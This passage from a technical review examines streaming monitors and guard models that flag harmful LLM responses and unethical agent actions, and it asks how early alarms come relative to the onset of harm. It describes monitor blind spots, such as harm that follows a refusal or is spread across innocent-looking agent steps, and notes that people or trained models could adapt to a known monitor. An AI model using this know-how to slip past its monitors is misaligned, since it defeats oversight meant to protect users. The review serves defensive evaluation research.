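| SentGuard, Safe-RLHF | 111 tokens | 18.7% | 21 tokens |
| SentGuard, StreamSafe | 180 tokens | 9.0% | 16 tokens |
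| SentGuard, XSTest | 273 tokens | 7.2% | 20 tokens |
| SentGuard, WildGuardTest | 473 tokens | 4.7% | 22 tokens |
| Streaming Content Monitor, FineHarm | 416 words | 18% | 75 words, or about 100 tokens |

These token counts are estimates, because multiplying an average share by an average length doesn't give the exact average number of tokens, but the pattern is clear. SentGuard looks nearly six times as fast on WildGuardTest as on BeaverTails when measured by the share of the response it reads, but almost equally fast when measured in tokens. It reads about two clauses on every dataset, and only the length of the responses changes.

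A small share of a long response can therefore be a lot of text. If the responses in Alibaba's test had the lengths in the table, the 10% mark would come at token 9 in an average harmful BeaverTails response and at token 47 in an average harmful WildGuardTest response. In a 4,000-token response, it would come at token 400, by which time a user could have read a full page.

Averages over detected responses have a different flaw. They leave out the misses, so a monitor can improve its average by missing the hard cases. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful responses, all at token 10. Another catches the same 50 at token 10 and 40 more at token 100. The second is better, but its average alarm comes at token 50, compared with token 10 for the first.

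Alibaba's 86.3% is the share of detected responses that the probe flagged within the first 10% of tokens, so it leaves out the harmful responses the probe missed. If the probe detected 85% of all harmful responses, which would fit its F1 scores, it would have flagged about 73% of all harmful responses within the first 10% of tokens and 78% within the first 20%. Yu and colleagues also exclude misses from their average first alarm, but they report the share of all harmful responses caught by the first or second clause. Monitors would be much easier to compare if papers reported the share of all harmful responses caught within fixed numbers of tokens, along with the false-alarm rate.

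### The "first token" of a reasoning model

Many services hide a reasoning model's chain of thought, so "first token" can mean the first token of either the reasoning or the answer. If a model reasons for 1,500 tokens, a probe at the first answer token can use 1,501 generated tokens, although the user has seen at most one. That is early for the user, but the probe has far more text to use than ForeSight had at its first token.

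Hidden reasoning thus lets a monitor read more without exposing the user to any of it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes can predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer will be harmful. They used seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters.

A probe that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, while probes that pooled all tokens reached 0.913 by averaging and 0.925 by taking maxima. The gap depends partly on the training data, because some of these probes were trained on existing datasets instead of the model's own reasoning. When all of them were trained on the model's own reasoning and the harmfulness of its answers, the last-token probe averaged about 0.855 and the probe that took maxima about 0.960.

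To follow the score during reasoning, Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a running maximum:

m_t = max(v_1, …, v_t)

Each v is a processed hidden state, and the maximum applies to each of its numbers separately. The probe's score can fall even though the numbers in m_t never do, because some of them count as evidence against harm. Without pooling, the score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the verdict could depend on which token someone checked.

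The pooled probes had a higher AUROC than language models that read the reasoning as text, which scored between 0.66 and 0.88. These figures are for complete reasoning, so they don't show how much of it a probe needs. It may not need much, since Ri and colleagues could predict refusal fairly accurately before any visible thinking. But the two studies used different targets, and the pooled probes also read the prompt, so the difference between the studies' scores doesn't measure what the reasoning adds.

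The hardest cases are those where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. These mismatches made up 3 to 12% of responses, depending on the model and the dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes detected only about 40% of them.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on how the probe's score changes over time, including its trend, peaks and fluctuations. Where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier added 21.7 points on average. In the most extreme case, a Gemma 4 12B probe trained on WildGuardMix scored 0.307 on another dataset, Aegis, while the second classifier reached 0.802. But 0.307 is worse than chance, which means the probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would give 0.693, so more than three-quarters of the improvement could come from correcting the direction.

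A monitor can safely wait until the reasoning ends only if nobody sees the reasoning. If a service displays the chain of thought, harmful instructions can appear there first, so the token count has to start at the first reasoning token. Yu and colleagues count this way on StreamSafe, so their average of 16 tokens is measured from the start of the reasoning and doesn't show how far into the answer a monitor has to read.

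## Does the alarm come before the harm?

An evaluator has to compare the position of the alarm with the marked start of the harm to tell which came first. De Negri and colleagues built an evaluation method called PREWARN around this comparison. So far they have applied it only to responses that get stuck in a loop, which makes their results indirect evidence about harmful content. The results do show that a monitor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its timing.

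### How PREWARN scores an alarm

The method needs two sets of responses with marked onsets. On the first set, the evaluator chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a fixed limit. The threshold then stays the same on the second set, where the evaluator records the position of the first alarm, a, and the onset, o, for each failing response. Three measures describe the timing:

early-warning rate = (failing responses with a < o) / (failing responses with any alarm)

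lead = median of (a − o) over failing responses with any alarm

warning coverage = (flagged tokens in the 256 positions before each onset) / (all tokens in those positions)

Suppose a loop starts at token 1,000 and the monitor flags only tokens 800 to 863 before then. The first alarm comes 200 tokens early, so this response contributes a lead of −200. The monitor flagged 64 of the 256 tokens before the loop, so the warning coverage is 25%.

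Each of the three measures can mislead on its own. The early-warning rate and the lead exclude failures that the monitor missed, so they should be reported with the share of failures detected. Flagging more tokens everywhere can raise warning coverage, so De Negri and colleagues also report how much the monitor flags before the 256-token window.

Some alarms will come before the onset by chance. To measure how many, the researchers simulate a monitor that flags each token with the same small probability, chosen to produce the same share of false alarms as the probe. The later the onset, the more often a random alarm comes before it.

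### Accurate probes that warn late

De Negri and colleagues tested three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. In the main test set, 3% to 9% of responses fell into a loop that lasted until the limit.

The probes are linear and read one layer. Their training labels turn positive 256 tokens before the loop, which explicitly trains them to warn in advance. At the 5% limit on false alarms, they flagged at least 99% of the loops on every model. Their AUROC was 0.999 on Apertus and Llama and 0.992 on Mistral. Their timing varied much more between models. The table gives the early-warning rate and the median lead in tokens.

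| False-alarm limit | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, +38 | 18%, +250 | 8%, +300 |
| 5% | 66%, −172 | 59%, −137 | 26%, +108 |
| 10% | 75%, −253 | 72%, −368 | 38%, +57 |
| Random alarms, 5% | 25%, +985 | 34%, +632 | 17%, +1,254 |

On Mistral, the probe detects the loop well but usually late. The choice of false-alarm limit matters just as much as the choice of model. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% on Llama moves the median alarm from 137 tokens before the loop to 250 tokens after it, although the AUROC stays the same.

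The table understates the probes' advantage over chance because its rates cover only the looping responses in which an alarm occurs. Random alarms occur in only about a third of looping responses, so they come before the loop in roughly 8% of all looping responses on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 6% on Mistral. The probes flag nearly every loop, so their rates over all loops are close to those in the 5% row.

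Part of the advantage may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a normal response would have ended, so a probe that tracked only length would often fire before the loop. None of the six untrained rules in the comparison tests this properly, because the only one based on length fires only at the last token. A rule that flags every response past some shorter length would be a useful addition.

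The probes gave early warnings less often on programming and medical questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. The early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three. Random alarms reached 22%, 14% and 20%, so the probe did worse than chance on Mistral by this measure. However, the thresholds were stricter than intended on these questions, flagging only about 0.3% of normal responses instead of 5%. The rates for Llama and Mistral are close to those at the 1% limit in the table, so the signal may have transferred to these questions better than the threshold did. The Apertus rate is based on only 24 loops.

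The adapted probes, which have added trainable components, gave early warnings only slightly more often. On Apertus, adapting the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% but the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. The adapted probe also flagged 35% of the tokens before the 256-token window, compared with 6% for the plain one. Most of the additional flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm, so a system that stops at the first alarm would gain little from them.

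### Why AUROC hides the timing

A rule that uses only the length of the response had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. It flags a response at token 4,096, which every loop reaches and almost no normal response does. By then the loop has typically run for around 3,000 tokens or more, so the rule never gives advance warning.

AUROC doesn't take into account when a score occurs in a response. To show how much it can miss, De Negri and colleagues rearrange the scores of real probes in two ways. The first shuffles the scores within each response, which scatters high scores across its whole length. The second keeps only the highest score and sets the rest to the minimum. Both versions have exactly the same AUROC as the original. At a 1% false-alarm limit, however, the early-warning rate is 95 to 96% with the shuffled scores and 1 to 2% when only the highest score is kept.

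No one could deploy the shuffled version, since it moves scores from the end of a response to the beginning, but the problem also affects the choice between real probes. The researchers ranked 27 training methods on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and checked how well each ranking predicted warning coverage on the test set. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for the AUROC ranking and 0.94 for the warning coverage ranking. A developer who picks the probe with the best AUROC may end up with one that warns poorly.

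*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. Researchers would report how well a classifier does with only metadata, such as prompt length. If that classifier is already nearly perfect, they shouldn't claim that their probe detects malicious content.

Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For those made before clinicians had ordered a first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, no better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that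 clinicians already suspected sepsis.

A harmfulness probe can likewise get a high AUROC by reacting to harmful text already in the response. Researchers could check this by recomputing AUROC using only the tokens before the harm begins. They would have to cut the harmless responses at similar positions, because a longer response has more chances to produce a high score. On the loops, even a probe with a high AUROC on this test might warn too rarely at the chosen threshold, so the test would complement PREWARN without replacing it.

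### What counts as on time for harmful content

Existing evaluations of harmful content use several timing rules, and most give no special credit for an alarm that comes before the harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a streaming guard on responses whose first unsafe sentence is annotated. An alarm counts as a hit only if it falls inside that sentence, and the guard's first alarm did so in nearly 86% of cases. Earlier alarms get no credit and appear separately in the results. The test contains no harmless responses.

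Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use the same annotated sentences with a more lenient rule. They count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the unsafe sentence, and as late after that. They chose the end because unsafe sentences often begin with neutral words, so marking the harm at the start would place it too early.

The rules can give the same alarm very different verdicts. In this example, the first unsafe sentence runs from token 41 to token 65.

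| First alarm | Qwen3Guard's rule | Rule of Kavumba and colleagues | PREWARN, onset at token 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 30 | Not a hit | On time | Early warning, lead −11 |
| Token 45 | Hit | On time | Detection, lead +4 |
| Token 60 | Hit | On time | Detection, lead +19 |
| Token 70 | Not a hit | Late | Detection, lead +29 |

Only the alarm at token 30 would stop the response before the unsafe sentence, but Qwen3Guard's rule gives it no credit. The more lenient rule gives it the same credit as an alarm at token 60, when the model has already written most of that sentence.

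Ant Group built SingStreamBench to test whether a guard stays silent on harmless openings and reacts promptly once unsafe content appears. By that standard, an alarm before the harm is a mistake. The benchmark marks where the harm begins, but De Negri and colleagues point out that Ant Group scores guards on it only by AUROC, over responses and over tokens. So its published scores don't measure how far ahead of the harm an alarm came or what share of alarms came early.

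Ant Group also trains its probe, SingProbe, not to activate on harmless openings. Its training method, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, gives less weight to low-scoring tokens in harmful responses, which favours detecting harm that has already appeared over predicting it. For a medical version of the probe, Ant Group reports that 55% of first activations came at or before the point where the error could be confirmed. This figure is closer to what PREWARN measures, but it counts alarms at the error itself as well as earlier warnings, and it concerns medical errors.

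SentGuard's rule doesn't use the onset of harm. Yu and colleagues report that the guard's first alarm came in sentence 1.72 on average, counted from the start of the response. An alarm in the second sentence is late if the harm began in the first, but a useful warning if it began in the fifth. Their training data already mark the first unsafe sentence, so similar annotations on the test sets would let them report leads too.

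### Training a guard to forecast

Kavumba and colleagues tried to get earlier alarms by changing what their guard learns. Their guard, StreamGuard, reads text, and its main versions use Llama 3 models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. A conventional streaming guard learns to recognise the first point at which the text is unsafe. StreamGuard instead learns the expected harm of the finished response, given the prompt x and the text so far:

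V(x, y_1, …, y_t) = E[harm(complete response) | x, y_1, …, y_t]

A conventional guard may classify the unfinished sentence "To build a bomb, first you must" as safe because it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score if most continuations would include them.

To estimate V for training, Kavumba and colleagues had four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, each write four continuations. A guard model scored all 16 completed responses for harm, and the average score became the training target. ProbGuard's training also uses sampled continuations, but StreamGuard learns from those of a mixture of other models, and the model it monitors may be more or less likely to continue harmfully than they are.

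The test has 813 harmful responses. Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard models of similar sizes, which they ran in strict mode. The last column shows what share of the flagged responses the guard flagged on time.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | On time, among alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 97.6% |
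| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 97.1% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 97.7% |

StreamGuard has a better on-time rate almost entirely because it misses fewer responses. Among the responses each guard flagged, the share flagged on time is nearly identical for both. StreamGuard may still have fired earlier within the unsafe sentence, or before it, but the timing rule doesn't measure that.

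The test also gives a guard very little chance to warn before the harm, because the annotated sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. Only about 73 of the 813 have a complete sentence before it. A guard that flagged every response immediately would get a perfect on-time rate, because all of the responses are harmful. Kavumba and colleagues check false alarms on a different dataset, the harmless responses in XSTest, where the largest StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and the largest Qwen3Guard 4.6%. So StreamGuard doesn't seem to get its results by flagging everything.

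Changing the training target affects the timing. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 harm scores as the target instead of the average, the on-time rate of the largest StreamGuard model rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on XSTest rose to 6.8%. With the lowest score as the target, the on-time rate fell to 82.5% and late alarms increased from 2.5% to 9.0%. The timing also depends on which model wrote the continuations used for training. Training on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone gave an on-time rate of 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B alone.

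De Negri and colleagues have cleaner evidence that forecasting labels help. On Apertus, they trained probes on every token and varied only where the positive labels began. The early-warning rate was 55% when the labels began at the loop, 59% when they began 256 tokens earlier, and 65% when they began 1,024 tokens earlier. Even a probe trained only to recognise loops can therefore often warn of them in advance.

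### The closest test on harmful content

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) is closer to PREWARN than the other evaluations of harmful content are. Zibakhsh and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe validation responses, then measured the delay from the start of the annotated unsafe sentence. They used the same 813 responses as Kavumba and colleagues.

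Their own monitor, ToRA, adds small trainable components to the top half of Qwen3-0.6B's layers. The adapted layers run beside the original ones, so the monitor can learn features for safety without changing what the model writes. The other two monitors are SingProbe and the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard.

| Monitor and false-alarm limit | Harmful responses flagged | First alarm inside the unsafe sentence | Median delay |
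|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA, 5% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens |
| SingProbe, 5% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| ToRA, 1% | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe, 1% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |

The median alarm comes 5 to 7 tokens after the unsafe sentence begins, so by PREWARN's definition these monitors usually detect harm after it has begun rather than warn of it beforehand. Since the unsafe sentence is usually the first, the alarm still typically comes within the first ten tokens of the response.

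Zibakhsh and colleagues don't report how many alarms came before the unsafe sentence, but their table gives a rough maximum. If both percentages in the table are shares of all 813 responses, as they seem to be, then at the 5% limit between 8% and 10% of the responses had a first alarm outside the unsafe sentence, some before it and some after. Early warnings were therefore rare in this test, as they had to be, because the unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of the responses.

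The false-alarm rates also changed on new data. At the thresholds set for the 5% false-alarm limit, ToRA flagged 8.3% of safe BeaverTails responses, Qwen3Guard 8.6% and SingProbe 4.8%. So SingProbe's detection rate was lower partly because its threshold was stricter on this data.

ToRA's training labels treat every token before the onset of harm as safe, so it detects harm once it starts but doesn't predict it. Its highest score had a median of 0.002 before the unsafe sentence and 0.984 once the sentence began. The onset labels did make detection faster. In a small trial without them, ToRA flagged a similar share of harmful responses, but its median delay was 25 tokens.

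De Negri and colleagues take another approach with PreAct-Bench, which tests monitors for AI agents. The benchmark cuts off the record of an agent's actions before the first openly unethical step, and the monitor must predict whether one will follow. Every correct alarm therefore comes before the harm. But the benchmark scores monitors by F1 on equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases and doesn't set a limit on false alarms.

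Applying PREWARN to harmful responses would require a stronger baseline as well as new data. Random alarms are too weak a comparison there, because a monitor that reads only the prompt can raise all its alarms before the first token. If a response turns harmful at token 120, such a monitor gets a lead of about −120 without reading any of the response. A probe should therefore have to beat a prompt-only monitor at the same false-alarm limit. The harmless responses should include refusals of harmful requests, since otherwise a probe could separate harmful from harmless responses just by recognising the request.

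### Who decides where the harm begins?

Every lead depends on where an annotator puts the onset. For the loops, De Negri and colleagues put it at the first token of the first cycle, before anyone could see that the text would repeat. If they had put it at the start of the second cycle, each lead would have shifted by the length of the first cycle. With cycles of 120 tokens, Mistral's median lead would have changed from +108 to −12 with the same probe.

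A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the onsets first, and four people then reviewed the test set. The reviewers confirmed 97 to 99% of the loops it had marked, and kept the model's onset in 74% of the confirmed cases on Apertus, 87% on Mistral and 92% on Llama. On the Apertus responses to programming and medical questions, switching from the model's labels to the reviewers' labels changed the probe's median lead from −68 to +33 and lowered its early-warning rate from 58% to 46%. The review also removed two of the 26 loops, but most of the change must come from the corrected onsets. Only one person reviewed each response, so we don't know how often two reviewers would have agreed.

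Loops are probably easier to mark than harm, because a reader can point to the text that repeats. In a harmful response, the onset could be the phrase in which the model agrees to help, the start of the first unsafe sentence, its first harmful word, or the point where the instructions become usable. In the earlier example, the unsafe sentence runs from token 41 to token 65. If its first harmful word is at token 48, an alarm at token 45 comes 4 tokens after the sentence starts (a lead of +4), 3 tokens before the harmful word (−3) and 20 tokens before the sentence ends (−20).

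This matters more for harmful content because the measured delays are only 5 to 7 tokens, shorter than most sentences. On Llama and Mistral, 97% of the language model's onsets were within 64 tokens of the reviewers', which is acceptable when the median alarm comes more than 100 tokens before or after the loop. With the much shorter delays on harmful responses, the annotation rule alone may determine whether an alarm counts as early or late.

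The choice of annotator can also change which monitor looks best. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe had the highest AUROC, at 0.986, compared with 0.945 for Qwen3Guard and 0.928 for ToRA, although it had detected the fewest harmful responses in the other test. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the language model that marked where harm begins in SingStreamBench also annotated SingProbe's training data. SingProbe may therefore have scored well because it learned to reproduce that model's labels.

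Marking an onset also requires first deciding what is harmful, and public datasets disagree about that. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* addresses this with a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model that judges complete texts, switching from strict to loose lowered F1 from 90.8 to 76.3 on the prompts in Aegis but raised it from 68.3 to 80.7 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. According to the report, datasets disagree less about responses than about prompts.

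The choice between a strict and a loose policy can also change where the harm begins. If a response contains a controversial sentence at token 30 and a clearly unsafe one at token 90, the harm begins at token 30 under the strict policy and at token 90 under the loose one. An alarm at token 60 is then 30 tokens late under the strict policy but 30 tokens early under the loose one.

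## Which harms does a monitor of only the opening miss?

A monitor that reads only the first k tokens misses a harmful response if neither those tokens nor the prompt distinguishes it from a harmless one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Harm can also follow a disclaimer, or even a refusal, when the model declines and then gives the procedure anyway. A monitor that has learned to treat refusals as safe will label such a response safe with high confidence.

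Some responses are harmful only as a whole, with no single harmful sentence, as with much of the implicit harm that *AERIC* targets. Harm can also build up over several turns of a conversation, even if a moderator would not object to any single response. Lenin and colleagues name slow escalation as a reason to monitor output, but their guard scores one response at a time, and they leave scoring whole conversations to future work. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may behave normally for most of a run and do the damage near the end.

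### The bound

Suppose that a share q of harmful responses look exactly like certain harmless ones for the first k tokens. A monitor of those tokens can't treat the two differently. If it flags a share f of the harmless look-alikes, it also flags a share f of the harmful responses that resemble them. Even if it catches every other harmful response,

catch rate ≤ (1 − q) + q·f

With q = 20%, the limits are:

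| Harmless look-alikes flagged (f) | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 95% |

The overall false positive rate depends on how common the look-alikes are. If one harmless response in ten is a look-alike, a monitor that catches 95% of harm has to flag at least 7.5% of all harmless responses. This bound already assumes a perfect classifier, so a better one can't lower it.

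The value of q depends on what the monitor reads. A hidden state may contain signs of later harm that the text doesn't, so q could be smaller for a probe than for a guard model. The prompt also makes many responses whose harm begins after token k predictable, so q isn't simply the share of such responses. Measuring q properly would require harmless responses with the same prompts and openings as the harmful ones, which few datasets have. People and trained models with information about a monitor can also adapt to it, so q may be higher in use than in any fixed dataset.

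### Where does harm begin in the datasets?

In most of the data that researchers use, harm seems to begin almost immediately. Lenin and colleagues first trained their guard on 478,532 responses. Of the 144,721 unsafe ones, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. They attribute this to the models that wrote the harmful answers, which tend to start answering at once. In the 813 responses that Kavumba and colleagues used, the unsafe sentence came first in 91% of cases.

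Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a very different result in *Kelp*, with the first harmful word appearing within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of their samples. Some of this gap must come from the definitions. If a response opens with "The easiest way to get into a locked car is", the unsafe passage starts at the first token, but the first harmful word comes later, if there is one at all. The data also differ, because they collected responses from ordinary safety-trained models. They argue that harm from such models can be brief and come in the middle of a response. If they are right, datasets of answers from very compliant models understate how often deployed models turn harmful late.

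I think benchmarks of direct requests make early detection look easier than it is, because the harm starts immediately and the request usually predicts it.

Lenin and colleagues tested how much a guard can rely on the request. They built 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt. One response turns harmful partway through and the other never does. The guard from the first round of training handled the pairs as follows:

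| Guard fired on | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful response | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 40.4% |
| Only the harmless response | 0% |

On the harmful responses, the guard's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm, which counts as an early warning with a lead of −40 under PREWARN's definition. But in about three-quarters of the pairs where the guard flagged the harmful response, it also flagged the harmless one, so most of its apparent early warnings were reactions to the prompt.

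Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard classifies the prompt instead of the response. This seems slightly too strong, because on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, the same guard flagged none of the roughly 200 safe responses. It must therefore use something in the response. I suspect it can distinguish a refusal from an answer, but not a harmful answer from a careful one.

A test in *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a related ambiguity. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise alarms before the marked token. Fang and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to keywords, but the monitors could also have been correctly predicting the harm. Only testing them on harmless responses to the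 same prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

### How HaloGuard 2.0 handles late harm

HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, is a streaming guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its training addresses harm that appears late in a response more directly than that of most guard models.

The onset of an unsafe training response is the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. Tokens before the onset are labelled "safe", and the rest are labelled "unsafe". If a response opens with a refusal and then gives a procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts. Where a response changes from safe to unsafe, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count three to five times as much in training, because the guard learns from them when to fire.

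For the first round of training, a judge model quoted the passage that made each response unsafe, and software located the quotation in the text. For the second round, Lenin and colleagues generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. This second set has 106,043 responses, and 51.2% of its unsafe ones begin with harmless text. Each unsafe response is paired with a safe response to the same prompt.

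The twins were necessary. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts, false alarms halved but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard had started to classify whole topics as safe. In another early attempt, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each text. In the final data, the same model writes both twins.

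At run time, the guard fires if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. Requiring a longer run of high scores would prevent more false alarms but could miss harmful answers that are only a few tokens long.

The released guard averages the weights of the models from the two rounds. Its average F1 over six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8 after the first round, and it raises 38% fewer false alarms. The researchers tuned the two thresholds on those same benchmarks, but when they chose them on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score was still 83.3. The guard does poorly on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts. It misses 30.1% of harmful responses there, slightly more than before the second round.

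Averaging the two models also weakens the detection of late harm. In an earlier version of the second round, the averaged guard had an average F1 of 81.0 and an "onset recall" of 47.6%, while the second-round model alone had an F1 of 76.3 and an onset recall of 72.6%. Lenin and colleagues don't define onset recall precisely, but it is presumably the share of harmful responses that the guard catches once the harm begins, on test pairs where it begins partway through. If so, the averaged guard missed more than half of the late harm despite its higher F1. Lenin and colleagues don't report onset recall for the released version. The test pairs also come from the same process as the second-round training data, which should make them easier for both models.

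### Predicting an agent's harmful action

An agent's first few steps are the equivalent of a response's opening. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the steps before the openly unethical one are written to look harmless. In one example, an agent handling PhD admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with particular staff. Each step is defensible, but together they make it easier to favour candidates chosen in advance.

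The benchmark has 1,000 paired ethical and unethical runs in five fields, all written by GPT-5-mini. The two runs in a pair share a task, so the topic alone can't separate them. The researchers also replaced telltale phrases such as "frame as" in the unethical runs. Monitors receive either all of the harmless-looking steps or only the first 40%. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the five fields.

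| Monitor | First 40% of the steps | All steps before the unethical one |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.87–0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17–0.34 | 0.71–0.89 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00–0.11 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.00–0.07 | 0.04–0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70–0.93 | 0.52–0.71 |

A monitor that called every run unethical would score 0.67, so the probe's average of 0.77 is a modest result. Qwen3Guard scores far below 0.67 because it rarely flags a run. It can't predict the harm, but it can recognise it, since it scored between 0.70 and 1.00 when its input included the unethical step itself.

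With 40% of the steps, the probe catches almost nothing. The early steps may still contain some signal, because F1 depends on a threshold, and one that suits long records may be far too high for short ones. AUROC at each length would be more informative. More surprisingly, GPT-4o does better with fewer steps. The paper doesn't explain this, and I wonder whether the wording of some early steps still reveals the harm.

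Letting the monitor reason before answering usually made it worse. For the largest Qwen3 model, average F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.588. GPT-5-mini classified the errors, and in most of them the monitor either trusted anything that looked like a proper procedure or judged each step separately and missed the pattern. A monitor faces the second problem when harm is spread over many innocent sentences.

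The test data contain equal numbers of ethical and unethical runs, which makes the monitors look better than they would if unethical runs were rarer. If only 8% of runs were unethical, about two-thirds of Gemma 3 27B's alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms on these data but would miss 31% of the unethical runs. The 8% comes from the share of malicious user requests, and the real rate of misbehaviour by agents may be much lower. The runs are also synthetic and only 5 to 10 steps long, so the results may not apply to agents that take hundreds of steps.

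### Predicting that an agent will fail

There is more data on agents that fail at their task than on agents that do harm. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a small recurrent network on records of web browsing, customer service and command-line work, among other tasks. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps:

r_t = P(the run fails within H more steps | the task and steps 1 to t)

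The training labels can be assigned from the final result alone. If a run of 20 steps fails and H is 3, steps 17 to 20 are positive examples and all earlier steps are negative. If H is infinite, every step of a failed run is positive.

They set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, and the actual rates in the settings below were 7 to 12%. I used their figures for recall and lead to calculate how far the run had got when the alarm went off. Lead is the share of the run remaining at that point.

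| Benchmark | Failures caught, H = 3 | Run completed at the alarm | Failures caught, H = ∞ | Run completed at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 93% | 66% | 39% |
| τ²-Bench | over 99% | 83% | 88% | 37% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 92% | 70% | 20% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 77% | 88% | 29% |

A monitor trained to predict eventual failure fires much earlier, but it misses more than one in ten failures on all four benchmarks and about a third on two of them. Its average alarm still comes 20% to 40% of the way through the run, so an opening of one or two steps would often be too short.

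These figures may overstate how well the monitor warns early, because every test task also occurs in the training data. A monitor could learn which tasks are hard and flag them before the agent has done anything wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. This comparison is the agent version of HaloGuard's matched pairs. Huang, Hu and colleagues say they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

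Failure is probably also easier to predict than harm. A failing agent often leaves errors and repeated attempts in the record, while one about to do something harmful may be doing its task well.

A run can also continue after a harmful action, so *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses a stricter target, in which the monitor predicts a separate risk for the current action and for each of up to five later ones. If the third action will publish something in breach of a release policy, the monitor should flag that action, not just the whole run. This is more useful to someone deciding where to intervene, but the monitor has to predict much more precisely.

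### Doesn't continuous scoring solve this?

A streaming monitor can keep scoring until the response ends, so it can still catch harm that follows a harmless first paragraph, and the 1 − q bound for the first k tokens no longer applies. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens wherever they occur. With a threshold of four, it might stop one response at token 10 and another at token 800.

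I think continuous scoring is a good reply to the worry about late harm, at least within a single response. But relying on it means giving up the claim that a few tokens are enough. If a response turns harmful at token 600 and the monitor fires at token 605, the delay is only five tokens, but the monitor still needed 605 tokens to detect the harm. Continuous scoring can detect harm soon after it begins, which is different from forecasting it accurately at the first token.

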